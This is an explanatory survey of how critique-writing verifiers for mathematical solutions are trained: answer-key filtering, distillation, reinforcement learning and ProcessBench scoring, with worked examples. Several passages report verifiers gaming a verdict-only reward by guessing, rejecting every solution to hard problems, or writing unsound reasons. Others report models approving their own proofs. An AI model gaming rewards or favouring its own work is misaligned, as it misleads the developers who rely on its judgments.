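# Sources of training data for verifiers that write critiques

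## What a critique-writing verifier is trained on

A critique-writing verifier is a language model that reads a problem and a proposed solution, writes a critique explaining what is right or wrong with the solution, and ends with a verdict of correct or incorrect. Researchers also call these models generative verifiers, generative reward models or critic models. Developers use them to choose among several solutions from another model, or to provide the reward when training a model by reinforcement learning. Most of the evidence about them comes from mathematics, where a short program can usually compare a final answer with the known one.

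Shi and Jin (2025) point out in *Heimdall* that good training examples are scarce. Developers can get around this shortage in four ways. They can sample many critiques and keep those whose verdict is consistent with the known final answer. They can use critiques from a model that is stronger or has more information. They can estimate which steps of a solution are correct by completing the solution many times from each step, then select critiques that agree with those estimates. They can also pay people to provide examples.

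### A worked item

A school word problem shows what the verifier has to produce. It comes from Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, who trained a critique-writing verifier named GenRM. Carol spends four hours writing a song, half as long recording it, and 90 minutes editing it. What percentage of her working time went on editing? A language model offered this solution:

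1. Recording took half of 4 hours, which is 2 hours.
2. The total is 4 + 2 + 1.5 = 7.5 hours.
3. Editing took (90 / 7.5) × 100 = 12% of the time.

Step 3 divides minutes by hours. The right figure is (1.5 / 7.5) × 100 = 20%. (Taken literally, the expression in step 3 comes to 1,200, so there is a second slip in it.)

GenRM's critique marks step 1 correct. It marks step 2 wrong for not converting the 90 minutes to hours, although step 2 uses 1.5 hours and the critique's corrected total is the same 7.5. It then marks step 3 wrong for not giving the editing time in hours, calculates 20%, and ends with the verdict "No". The complaint about step 2 is false, even though the researchers chose this critique to show the method working.

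For comparison they trained a score-only verifier, which outputs a number between 0 and 1 and writes nothing. It put the same solution at 0.8414, which is to say probably correct. Training such a model takes only solutions and labels. If $r$ is its score, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{correct}}[\log r]\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{incorrect}}[\log(1-r)],$$

which falls as correct solutions score nearer 1 and incorrect ones nearer 0. A reader of the 0.8414 cannot tell which step the model got wrong, or whether any particular step affected the number at all.

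### Solution, label, text

A training example for a critique-writing verifier has three parts: a problem and its solution, a label marking whether the solution (or each step of it) is correct, and a written critique. The solutions nearly always come from a language model. The labels and critiques often come from different sources, so it helps to think of each recipe as pairing a label source with a critique source.

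| Recipe | Where the label comes from | Where the critique text comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Keep critiques whose verdict fits the final answer | A check of the final answer against the known one | The model in training, or one of similar strength |
| Copy a teacher | The same check, or the teacher's own verdict | A stronger model, or one that can see a solution with the right answer |
| Match critiques to rollouts | The share of completions from a given step that reach the right answer | A language model whose step verdicts agree with that share |
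| Human annotation | Annotators | Annotators, or a language model whose verdicts agree with theirs |

Final answers, rollouts (completions of a partial solution) and annotators mostly supply labels, while language models mostly supply text and occasionally labels.

These pairings can be mixed. In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025), the model being trained writes several critiques of each item, and the researchers keep the ones that reach the known judgment, with no teacher model involved. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) apply the same filter to a much larger model's evaluations of about 109,000 pairs of responses, keeping those that matched the dataset's preference. A few toy tasks don't need a language model to write the critiques. For sorting words alphabetically, Zhang and colleagues used a program, so the critiques contain no mistakes.

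### Two ways of training

The simpler method is next-token prediction on the critiques that survive the filter. Let $x$ be the problem, the solution and an instruction to verify it, and let $y$ be the critique followed by the verdict word. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right],$$

so the model becomes more likely to produce each token $y_t$ of the critique, given everything before it. Every token counts equally. The verdict is one word at the end of perhaps a few hundred, and the rest of the loss comes from the reasons. Had the Carol critique been a training example, the false complaint about step 2 would have carried about as much weight as the true one about step 3.

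Reinforcement learning does without the text. The example shrinks to a problem, a solution and a label, as in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026). The model writes its own critique and verdict, and a rule compares the verdict $y'$ with the label $y$. In Heimdall, Shi and Jin's verifier for competition mathematics, the reward is

$$R(y, y') = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y' = y,\\ -1 & \text{if } y' \neq y. \end{cases}$$

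With this reward alone, accuracy on solutions to the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 62.5% to 94.5%. Shi and Jin sampled 16 solutions to each problem and threw out every problem where all 16 were right or all 16 were wrong. If those problems stay in, a model can earn reward by learning which problems are hard and rejecting every solution to them, without finding any mistakes. Training on the unfiltered set gave visibly lower accuracy.

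This reward does not depend on the critique. A verifier can earn it by guessing, which works half the time on a balanced set, or by writing nonsense that ends in the right word. Chen and colleagues measured how such a reward affects the reasons a model gives when judging which of two responses is better. They trained a model on written evaluations, then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded the verdict but not the reasons. Accuracy of the verdict rose from 72.75% to 74.93%, while accuracy of the judgments on individual criteria, which are supposed to justify the verdict, fell from 58.62% to 54.28%. Because this is preference judging, the size of the effect may not carry over to mathematics, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the subject.

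### From a verdict to a score

A bare "Yes" or "No" cannot rank ten solutions. To get a number, one lets the model write its critique and then reads off the probability it assigns to "Yes" as the next word. When the judgment concerns a single step, a common variant compares only the two candidate words. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, write it as

$$r = \frac{e^{q_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{q_{\text{yes}}} + e^{q_{\text{no}}}},$$

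where the $q$'s are the model's raw scores for the two words.

One critique may go astray, so Zhang and colleagues sample $K$ of them and average:

$$r_K = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid \text{problem, solution, critique}_i).$$

They normally use $K = 32$ critiques, which gave the Carol solution a score of 0.2498. If each critique ended with a probability near 0 or 1, about eight accepted the solution and 24 rejected it, so a single critique would have been rather unreliable.

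Turning scores back into decisions requires a threshold. The verifier can then mistakenly accept flawed work (a false acceptance) or reject correct work (a false rejection). Shi and Jin report how often these mistakes occur as false positive and false negative rates. Both rates fell as they took majority votes over more critiques, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME solutions levelled off at about 97.5%. They attribute the remaining failures to biases in the model that more sampling cannot remove.

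Other ways of combining critiques reduce one kind of error but increase the other. The proof verifier in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) accepts a proof only if all eight separate passes accept it. Suppose each pass misses a certain flaw 70% of the time, independently of the others. Then all eight miss it with probability $0.7^8 \approx 0.06$. But if each pass accepts a correct proof 95% of the time, all eight accept it with probability $0.95^8 \approx 0.66$, so the verifier rejects about a third of correct proofs. Real passes come from one model and tend to make the same mistakes, so both effects will be weaker than this arithmetic suggests.

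### Wrong labels and wrong reasons

A training example can be bad in two ways. One is a label error, where the label misstates whether the solution or step is correct. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) gives the example of a rule that compares answers as text and so fails to match "2 hours" with "120 minutes". The rule then labels a correct solution incorrect, which pushes the verifier towards false rejection.

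Labels based on the final answer can also be wrong in the other direction, marking a solution correct when it reaches the right answer through a faulty step. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens in solutions by twelve open models of the time, using steps marked by human experts. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on the grade-school set GSM8K, 18.8% on the harder MATH set, and 32.2% and 51.8% on the olympiad-level sets OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH.

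Whether that is an error depends on what the verifier is asked to judge. Heimdall prompts its verifier to judge only whether the final answer is right, and the label is accurate for that task. It becomes an error when it is used to teach a model that the reasoning is sound.

An unsound critique is one whose verdict matches the label but whose stated reasons are wrong. Zhang and colleagues print a clear case, from their own trained verifier. The problem asks for $\sqrt{53}$ in simplest form, and the solution runs

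$$\sqrt{53} = \sqrt{49+4} = \sqrt{49} + \sqrt{4} = 7 + 2 = 9.$$

The mistake is at the second equals sign, which treats the root of a sum as the sum of the roots. The critique instead rejects the first step, wrongly claiming that 53 cannot be split into 49 and 4, and falsely adds that $\sqrt{53}$ is a prime number. It then marks the second step wrong only because it follows the first. The verdict "No" matches the label "incorrect", so a filter that compares the two would keep this critique as a training example.

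Cleaner labels would not fix this, because the label was already correct. The same thing happens with much more capable models. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, asked two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, to compare two sets of short advertisements. Both chose the set that the human expert preferred. The expert had listed four points, including that the losing advertisements omitted the product's name and exceeded the length limit. o3 found three of these points, while o3-mini found none and praised the winning set's emoji.

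### Two tests

Best-of-N is one of the two tests researchers mostly use to judge verifiers. A fixed model writes $N$ solutions to each problem, the verifier scores them, and the top-scored one becomes the answer. The test measures the share of problems solved. Zhang and colleagues raised that share on GSM8K from 73% to 93.4% by using GenRM as the verifier.

Best-of-N is close to how people use verifiers, but it is a coarse measure because it depends only on the order of the scores within a problem. A verifier that scores every correct solution 0.9 and every flawed one 0.8 gets a perfect result, yet it would accept every flawed solution at a threshold of 0.5. Best-of-N also counts a right answer reached through faulty reasoning as a success. If none of the $N$ solutions is right, no verifier can help, which is partly why Zheng and colleagues object that the result depends heavily on the model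 that wrote the solutions.

ProcessBench has 3,400 mathematical solutions with expert annotations. The verifier must identify the first wrong step or say that there is none. The test stops at the first error because it is debatable whether a later step is wrong if it follows correctly from a false premise. Verifiers that only produce scores can also be tested this way. For example, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) counts the first step that scores below 0.5 as the verifier's answer.

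The result is a figure called F1. Elsewhere F1 usually combines precision and recall, and *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) describes the ProcessBench score in those terms. By Zheng and colleagues' own definition, however, it is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, $a$ on flawed solutions and $b$ on correct ones:

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

Take the score-only verifier that they trained on human step labels. On the GSM8K part of the test it found the first wrong step in 53.1% of flawed solutions and passed 95.3% of correct ones, so

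$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 53.1 \times 95.3}{53.1 + 95.3} = \frac{10120.9}{148.4} \approx 68.2.$$

The ordinary average would be 74.2. F1 is the harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower of the two accuracies and falls further below the ordinary average as they move apart. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small general mathematics model, accepted every correct solution in the same set but caught only 15.5% of the flawed ones. Its ordinary average is almost 58, but its F1 is 26.8, which better reflects that it accepts nearly every solution.

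The verifier's 95.3% accuracy on correct solutions means that it falsely rejected 4.7% of them. Its 53.1% accuracy on flawed solutions means that it falsely accepted at most 46.9% of them, since rejecting a solution but blaming the wrong step also counts as a failure. The exact false acceptance rate can't be worked out from F1 alone. QwQ-32B-Preview, which writes critiques, also accepted 95.3% of correct solutions but found the error in 81.6% of flawed ones, for an F1 of 88.0. It is a much larger model and had eight votes per solution, so its advantage can't be attributed to the written critiques alone.

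Final-answer accuracy and error-finding are different properties, so *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) recommends reporting a step-level score alongside final-answer accuracy. ProcessBench would have failed the $\sqrt{53}$ critique because it identifies the wrong step, while a test of the verdict alone would have passed it. But ProcessBench checks only the step number, so a critique that identifies the right step and gives a bad reason still gets full marks.

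## Keeping critiques whose verdict matches the final answer

Filtering critiques by the answer key is a form of rejection sampling that needs only problems with known answers. Researchers had already used rejection sampling to train models to solve problems, keeping the worked solutions that reached the right answer. Zhang and colleagues gave the first full account of the method for critique-writing verifiers when they trained GenRM.

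### The procedure

For the grade-school problems of GSM8K, the steps ran as follows.

1. Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model, wrote 50 solutions to each of about 7,200 training problems.
2. An answer checker compared each final answer with the known one and labelled the solution correct or incorrect.
3. The researchers drew at random up to 16 correct and 16 incorrect solutions per problem, and balanced the two classes equally for training.
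4. Gemini 1.0 Pro, now acting as critic, wrote critiques of each solution, ending in "Yes" or "No".
5. A filter kept the critiques whose verdict matched the label.
6. Smaller Gemma models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, trained on the surviving critiques by next-token prediction.

No person reads any of the text during this process. The caps in step 3 allow at most 7,200 × 32 = 230,400 solutions, and the main expense is generating the critiques of them.

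Balancing matters because Gemini 1.0 Pro solves about 73% of such problems, so a verifier that always answered "Yes" would be right about 73% of the time on an unbalanced set. The filter can also unbalance a set that the developer had already balanced. Suppose the critic accepts 90 of 100 correct solutions and rejects 40 of 100 incorrect ones. The filter then keeps 90 critiques of correct solutions and 40 of incorrect ones, so 69% of the training set ends in "Yes" and the developer has to balance the classes again.

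GenRM's training data also included correct solutions for the model to imitate, given a quarter of the weight of the critiques. Including some of this data improved verification, but too much made it worse.

The fine-tuned Gemma verifiers chose better solutions than Gemini 1.0 Pro, the model that wrote their training data, although Gemma is the less capable family. Gemini was prompted to critique the solutions and given 32 votes on each. GenRM, trained only on GSM8K, also raised the share of problems solved on MATH, a harder benchmark, from 28% to 44.6%.

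### A reference solution in view

Zhang and colleagues rejected the simplest version of this method, in which the critic sees only the problem and the solution, because so many lucky guesses passed the filter that the remaining critiques were often poor. They instead added a reference solution to the critic's prompt and told the critic to use it to find the wrong step. The reference could be any model-written solution that reaches the right final answer.

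One of their test problems shows why this should help. Tim cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to Netflix for $10 a month, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each but are 20% off when bought together. The problem is to find how much he saves. The solution misses the word "each", so it prices the pair at $10 × 80% = $8 and gets savings of $42. A score-only verifier gave this solution a score of 0.999. A critic that also had a correct solution would see that the pair costs $20 × 80% = $16 and that Tim saves $60 − $26 = $34. It would only have to find the first line where the two solutions differ, rather than find the error from scratch.

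The training examples leave out the reference because the finished verifier won't have one. But GenRM's critiques of new problems still contain lines headed "Expected Answer", which is the label the critic's prompt gives the reference. The verifier fills these lines with its own calculations, so it seems to have learned to work out each step again and compare.

In ablations, verifiers did markedly better when their training critiques were written with access to a reference. Training on more critiques per solution improved both verdict accuracy and Best-of-N performance. The researchers suspect this is because critiques of the same solution contain different mistakes, so the verifier is less likely to learn any particular one. Increasing the number of solutions per problem from 8 to 32 also helped.

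They added another test to guard against wrong labels. A solution's critiques enter the training set only if more than half of them agree with the answer checker. If the checker marks a correct solution incorrect because of how its answer is written, most critiques will still approve the solution. The plain filter throws those approvals out and keeps the few critiques that invent a fault, whereas the majority test drops the solution altogether. However, the majority test also drops wrong solutions whose flaw most critiques miss, and a verifier probably has the most to learn from those.

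A majority test can keep false critiques if the critic sees a faulty answer key. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, asked language models to find the first error in step-by-step solutions to very hard physics questions. They gave seven models 50 error-free solutions and told them that a wrong answer was the known correct one. On average, the models called these solutions faulty 58 percentage points more often than when they saw the true answer. In 83% of the new false verdicts, the model blamed a step in the reasoning rather than the conclusion. This increase puts the average rejection rate above one half, so a majority test would tend to keep critiques that invent faults. Wrong keys also aren't rare on hard material. Of 99 questions that the team reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense.

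### How guesses get through

A little algebra shows how many bad critiques guessing can leave in the training set. Take only solutions that really are wrong. Let the critic find the real flaw in a share $d$ of them, and let it guess "Yes" or "No" with equal chance on the rest. The critiques that found the flaw all pass the filter. So does half of the remainder, $(1-d)/2$, because the guess happened to be "No". Those critiques found nothing real, so the reasons they give are unsound. Their share of everything kept is

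$$\frac{(1-d)/2}{d+(1-d)/2}=\frac{1-d}{1+d}.$$

At $d = 0.4$, out of 100 critiques, 40 are sound, 30 reach the correct verdict by luck, and the filter discards the other 30. So 30 of the 70 critiques kept, or 43%, are unsound. Sampling more critiques makes the training set bigger but doesn't change this proportion.

Under a stricter filter, the critic must name the first wrong step or say that there is none. An eight-step solution then has nine possible answers, so a guess is right one time in nine. Of the 60 guesses, about 6.7 survive alongside the same 40 sound critiques, and the unsound share drops to 14%.

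| Share of flaws the critic finds ($d$) | Unsound share, verdict must match | Unsound share, first wrong step must match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 67% | 31% |
| 0.4 | 43% | 14% |
| 0.6 | 25% | 7% |
| 0.8 | 11% | 3% |

The calculation assumes that the labels are right, that a critic which finds the real flaw always explains it properly and rejects the solution, and that guesses spread evenly over the possible answers. The last assumption is the weakest. Models often lean towards approval, particularly of their own work. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a proof-writing model that tended to declare its own proof correct when it had to write and assess the proof in one go. For a critic with $d = 0.4$, the unsound share under the verdict filter falls from 43% to 23% if only a fifth of its guesses are "No", and rises to 55% if four-fifths are. Guesses about steps are also uneven. A critic that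 is guessing will probably pick the most complicated-looking step, which is also where errors tend to be, so 14% is likely too low. It may also name the right step but give a bad reason.

In preference judging, too, correct verdicts can come with flawed critiques. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge how similar models' critiques are to critiques written by people. Among correct verdicts, the share with a flawed critique was 44.24% for the 7-billion-parameter judge RM-R1, 33.62% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26.10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These shares may be somewhat too high, since a critique can differ from the human one and still be sound.

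In the same experiment, models solving MATH-500 problems almost never reached a right answer by bad reasoning. The proposed explanation is that a mathematical answer is hard to guess because there are so many possible answers. This is a good reason to expect rejection sampling to work better on solutions than on critiques, whose verdicts have only two possible values. However, right answers with bad reasoning may be more common in mathematics than this experiment suggests, since ProcessBench's annotators found errors in many solutions with right answers.

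### Right answers reached by flawed reasoning

The filter keeps the wrong critiques when solutions reach the right answer through a faulty step. Suppose a critic writes one critique for each of 100 such solutions and catches the fault in 60. The answer key labels all 100 solutions correct, so the filter discards the 60 critiques that found a real error and keeps the 40 that missed it. If the verifier is supposed to judge reasoning, those 40 train it to approve flawed solutions. A better critic would produce fewer of these bad examples, but the filter would still discard all of its good critiques of these solutions.

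How much GenRM's majority test helps depends on whether the critiques' errors are independent. Suppose each flawed solution gets four critiques, and each critique independently misses the fault 40% of the time. The test then keeps a solution only if at least three of its four critiques miss the fault, so bad approvals in the training set drop from 40 per 100 critiques to about 14. If the critic misses the same 40% of faults every time, the test removes none of these approvals.

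How often a solution reaches the right answer despite a faulty step depends heavily on the problem's difficulty. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small mathematics model, write eight solutions to each problem in four problem sets. They then annotated by hand a random sample of the solutions with right answers. A substantial share contained a faulty step, more on the olympiad problems of Omni-MATH than on GSM8K. ProcessBench shows the same rise with difficulty. Filtering critiques by the final answer therefore does the most harm on hard problems, where developers most want a verifier.

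Verifiers often miss a wrong step when the final answer is right. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues tested score-only verifiers on the 521 solutions of this kind in ProcessBench. Seven open verifiers from other groups identified the wrong step between 9.7% and 27.8% of the time, averaged over the four problem sets. One that the team had trained on human step labels reached 38.2%. A critic no better than that would wrongly approve more than 60 of every 100 such solutions, though a strong reasoning model would do better as a critic than these score-only models.

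The faults vary in kind and importance. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) classifies those found in one small model's solutions. Some errors don't affect the answer, as when a solution finds $x = -5$ instead of $5$ but the question asks for $|x|$. Other solutions apply a transformation without checking that it is allowed, or use an invalid method that happens to give the right number. The "miracle steps" of the title are cases where a confused derivation suddenly produces the correct expression, such as $x = 1003$, with no justification. In the olympiad solutions annotated for *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), most of the flaws are logical fallacies and guessing.

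More recent models look better. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote for physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard question set. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 (16%) contained an error. In eight of these, the error was in a line of exploration or the model repaired it before the end. Seven were false side remarks, seven were calculation slips that didn't change the answer, and only two were failures of the argument itself. In one of those two, the question asked whether fitting a mute to a violin raises or lowers a resonance frequency. The model argued that an amplitude goes down and answered "down", which is also correct for the frequency.

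By that count, only about 1% of the correct answers relied on an invalid argument, though 154 solutions is a small sample. The other 22 matter mainly for a verifier that must identify the first false step.

Showing the critic the right answer doesn't help it catch errors in solutions that reach that answer. When Yeadon and colleagues gave eight models the true answer, the share of wrong-answer solutions they flagged rose by 30 percentage points. On the 24 right-answer solutions with an error, the share flagged changed by −8 points (95% interval −20 to +3). A full reference solution could in principle help the critic spot a bad step by comparison, but the filter would still discard the critique that reported it.

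### Cleaning the positive examples

A correct final answer is the weakest evidence of valid reasoning when a question has few possible answers. *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2024) tested Llama-2 7B, a 2023 model, on StrategyQA, whose yes/no questions each require several facts. The model answered 59% correctly, but GPT-4, given the relevant facts, judged the reasoning valid in only 19% of those correct answers. By that measure, about 48 of every 100 solutions reached the right answer through invalid reasoning. On a sample of 100, GPT-4's judgments agreed fairly well with the researchers' own (a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

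The researchers then measured how such examples affect a verifier that outputs only a score, so the result concerns the labels and not the critiques. They trained it three times on the same number of examples, changing only the solutions labelled correct. The first set used wrong solutions with the right answer pasted on the end, the second used ordinary right-answer solutions, and the third used right-answer solutions whose reasoning GPT-4 had approved. The verifier then had to choose among five solutions to a question: one with valid reasoning, two with the right answer but invalid reasoning, and two with the wrong answer. After training on the pasted answers, it picked the valid solution about as often as chance, which is 20%. It did significantly better after training on the approved set than on the ordinary one. When the researchers mixed approved solutions into the ordinary set a tenth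 at a time, the verifier chose valid reasoning steadily more often, but how often it chose right answers hardly changed, so a developer who tracked only final-answer accuracy would have missed the difference.

GPT-4 was used only for measurement. The proposed remedy, REPS, needs no stronger model. It runs a knockout tournament among several correct-answer solutions to the same question. The model that wrote the solutions compares two at a time, repeating each comparison with the order alternated, and picks the one that is better supported by facts and more consistent. The majority winner advances, and the final winner becomes the positive training example for that question.

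This raised the share of test questions on which the verifier picked the validly argued solution:

| Question set | Ordinary positives | REPS positives |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 38.90% | 53.05% |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 36.02% | 40.90% |
| StrategyQA | 30.13% | 38.96% |

The gains in final-answer accuracy were smaller. When the verifier chose among five freshly sampled solutions, accuracy rose from 52.40% to 54.75% on ARC-Challenge and from 45.80% to 46.90% on DROP.

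A tournament always produces a winner, even if every entrant is invalid. With 19% of right-answer solutions valid and eight entrants drawn independently, $0.81^8 \approx 18\%$ of tournaments have no valid entrant. Kawabata and Sugawara also found that repeated comparison can amplify the model's preferences, notably for longer text. For a critique-writing verifier, REPS would filter the solutions labeled "correct" before they are critiqued, but it would not address guessing on the wrong solutions.

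### Matching every step

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, also used a filter but applied it to every step. Their verifier, ThinkPRM, starts from reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Without training, these models had practical problems as verifiers. Changing a few words in the instruction could move F1 by three or four points. Some outputs had no readable verdict because they looped until they hit the length limit or solved the problem again instead of checking the given solution.

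The researchers made training data by having QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, write four critiques of each solution or partial solution they took from PRM800K, a public dataset with human labels on each step. They kept a critique if it gave a readable verdict on every step, all of its verdicts matched the human labels, and it was at most 4,096 tokens long. They stopped once they had 1,000 such critiques, 486 of correct solutions and 514 of incorrect ones. The critiques average 1,037 tokens and together contain 8,099 step verdicts, about 1% of the labels in PRM800K.

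Fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter model on this set took four and a half hours on a single GPU. F1 on the two hardest parts of ProcessBench rose for every model the researchers tried, and by more than 70 points for the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters. That model must have started below 30, which is under the reported random baselines of 39.1 and 32.7, so much of its gain presumably came from learning to produce a readable verdict. A more informative comparison is with score-only verifiers built on the same base models and trained on all 712,000 human step labels, which ThinkPRM beat by up to 8 F1 points on ProcessBench. It also led them by 8% on physics questions and 4.5% on programming tasks, two areas neither kind of verifier had trained on.

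Khalifa and colleagues compared two filters by building two larger training sets. One kept critiques whose verdicts matched the human labels at every step, which left 65,000. The other ignored the intermediate steps and kept critiques whose verdict on the last step agreed with whether the final answer was right, which left 128,000. They trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on each set and used the resulting verifiers to guide a search for solutions to math problems. The verifier trained on the smaller, step-filtered set was substantially better.

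This is the most direct evidence that the final-answer filter lets in bad critiques, and that having twice as many examples doesn't make up for them. But the experiment used one small model, and it measured how well the verifier guides a search without counting the unsound critiques in either set. It also can't separate the filter's two faults, lucky guesses and approvals of flawed solutions that reach the right answer, because step labels reduce both.

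Even with step matching, the filter is weak on fully correct solutions. A critic that approves every step without reading it will pass the filter on all of these, whatever reasons it writes, and can be caught only on solutions that contain an error. In the set of 1,000, 92.3% of the step verdicts are "correct". Khalifa and colleagues note that spurious critiques may remain. They also found that once ThinkPRM labels a step incorrect, it becomes more likely to reject the steps after it.

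### Reinforcement learning as a running filter

Reinforcement learning on final-answer verdicts is the same filter applied continuously. The verifier in training writes a group of critiques of one solution, and each earns 1 if its verdict matches the final-answer label and 0 if not. In group relative policy optimisation, a common algorithm for this, each critique's weight in the update is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If a share $p$ of the group matches the label, the weights come to

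$$A_{\text{match}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},\qquad A_{\text{mismatch}}=-\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

If four of five critiques match, each of the four gets a weight of +0.5 and the other gets −2. If all five match, they have no effect on training. Training therefore moves the model towards the critiques a filter would keep and away from those it would discard. The critiques always come from the current model.

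The blind spots carry over, and one gets worse. In the earlier example of a right answer with a faulty step, if 60% of the critiques in the group catch the fault, then $p = 0.4$, because the label is "correct". The critiques that missed the fault get an advantage of +1.22, and the ones that found it get −0.82. The model therefore learns to stop writing the good critiques, whereas an offline filter only discards them.

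The class balance can also shift during training, because the model that writes the solutions may be learning at the same time. *RL Tango* (2025) alternates between training a solver and a verifier, with one verifier update for every three solver updates. Most solutions were wrong early on, and without a correction the verifier quickly learned to answer "incorrect" every time. The researchers fixed this by weighting each class by the inverse square root of its frequency. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* uses a simpler method, filling each batch with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions and excluding problems that the model never solves.

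Despite the blind spots, verdict rewards alone may be able to teach a model to check steps. Tango's verifier has to comment on every step, and it loses a little reward if a comment is missing or the numbering is off, but it gets no labels for whether each step is right. Trained from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, it reached an average F1 of 43.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 32.6 for the instruction-tuned version of the same model. On the two olympiad-level parts, it also beat Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a mathematics model about ten times its size. A plausible reason is that checking the steps is a good way to find out whether the answer is right, so rewarding correct verdicts also encourages the model to check steps.

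ProcessBench can't show when during training this happened, so the researchers also built a toy task with known step labels. The solver takes the last letter of each word in a list and joins the letters, one word per step. During training, the verifier became more accurate on both individual steps and whole solutions, though it was rewarded only for judging whole solutions. When the researchers froze the solver, the verifier soon stopped improving, which suggests it needs a changing supply of mistakes to learn from.

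The 2026 work on self-verification gives more indirect support. Qwen2.5 models trained only to judge their own solutions became better at judging those of a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 45.58% to 62.31%, the middle one's from 59.82% to 65.69%, and the largest one's (7 billion parameters) from 64.46% to 69.50%. They also solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them. The largest averaged 38.4% on six mathematical benchmarks, against 38.9% for its counterpart trained on solving, and its solutions were about a quarter as long. Lucky guessing is unlikely to explain these results. However, they measure only the accuracy of overall verdicts and final answers, so they don't show whether the verifier finds the right fault.

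There are good reasons to doubt how far the step-checking goes. In the letter task, a wrong step nearly always makes the final answer wrong, so a label for the whole solution is almost a label for its steps, but this isn't true of Olympiad problems. Tango's 43.9 is also well below the 56.5 that Zhang, Zheng and colleagues got from a score-only verifier trained on human step labels, although theirs started from a model specialised in mathematics. Tango also limits how much the verifier's step judgments count in the solver's training. Their weight starts at 0.1 under this algorithm and shrinks to 0.001, to reduce the risk that the solver learns to exploit them.

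The clearest evidence against rewarding only the verdict comes from preference judging. Chen and colleagues found that this reward improved the verdicts but made the reasons worse. Wang and colleagues also found that it made a judge's reasons agree less with those of human experts. When they gave the reward only if both the verdict and the reasons were right, agreement rose from 25% to 37%. Tango's letter task is some evidence that a verdict-only reward can instead improve the checking when bad reasoning seldom reaches a right answer.

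## Critiques written by a stronger or better-informed model

If a critic never finds a certain kind of mistake, sampling and filtering more of its critiques adds nothing except lucky guesses. Distillation avoids this limit by training the verifier, called the student, on critiques written by a stronger or better-informed model, called the teacher. GenRM is an example, since Gemini wrote the text that the smaller Gemma models learned from.

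### The procedure

1. **Choose a teacher.** It may simply be a more capable model. It may also be a model that sees a reference solution, or one that spends more computation on each item, for example by checking it 16 times and taking a vote. In the last two cases the teacher can be the same model as the student.
2. **Write its prompt.** The prompt settles whether the critique covers every step, whether it stops at the first error, and what counts as a fault.
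3. **Decide who supplies the label.** The teacher can write only the text, with the label coming from an answer key or from annotators. Otherwise the teacher's own verdict becomes the label.
4. **Filter.** With an outside label, the developer drops critiques that disagree with it. Without one, the developer can check only the format, or whether the teacher's attempts agree with each other.
5. **Train.** The student either imitates finished critiques, or writes its own and learns from how the teacher would have continued them.

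Step 3 determines whether the student learns the teacher's mistakes. Suppose the teacher misses a certain kind of flaw and approves solutions that contain it. An outside label removes those approvals, so the student merely gets no examples of that flaw. If the teacher also supplies the label, the approvals stay in the training data, and the student learns that such solutions are correct.

### A more capable teacher

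In the simplest version, a larger model supplies both the critique and the label. *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) is an early example for preference judging. It used equal numbers of prompts from two public collections, UltraFeedback and UltraInteract. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote two responses to each prompt, and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct chose the better one, then critiqued each response. The paper describes no filtering of these critiques for correctness.

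The student models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the teacher's critiques. They then wrote their own critiques for the training set and learned to produce a score from them. On RewardBench, a test that uses pairs of responses, they beat score-only verifiers by 4.65 and 5.84 percentage points.

When the researchers trained the score on the teacher's critiques instead of the student's own, accuracy fell by 5.60 points for the smaller student and 3.03 for the larger. This left the smaller student about a point below a verifier that writes no critiques. The smaller student had learned to score responses using critiques unlike those it would write itself.

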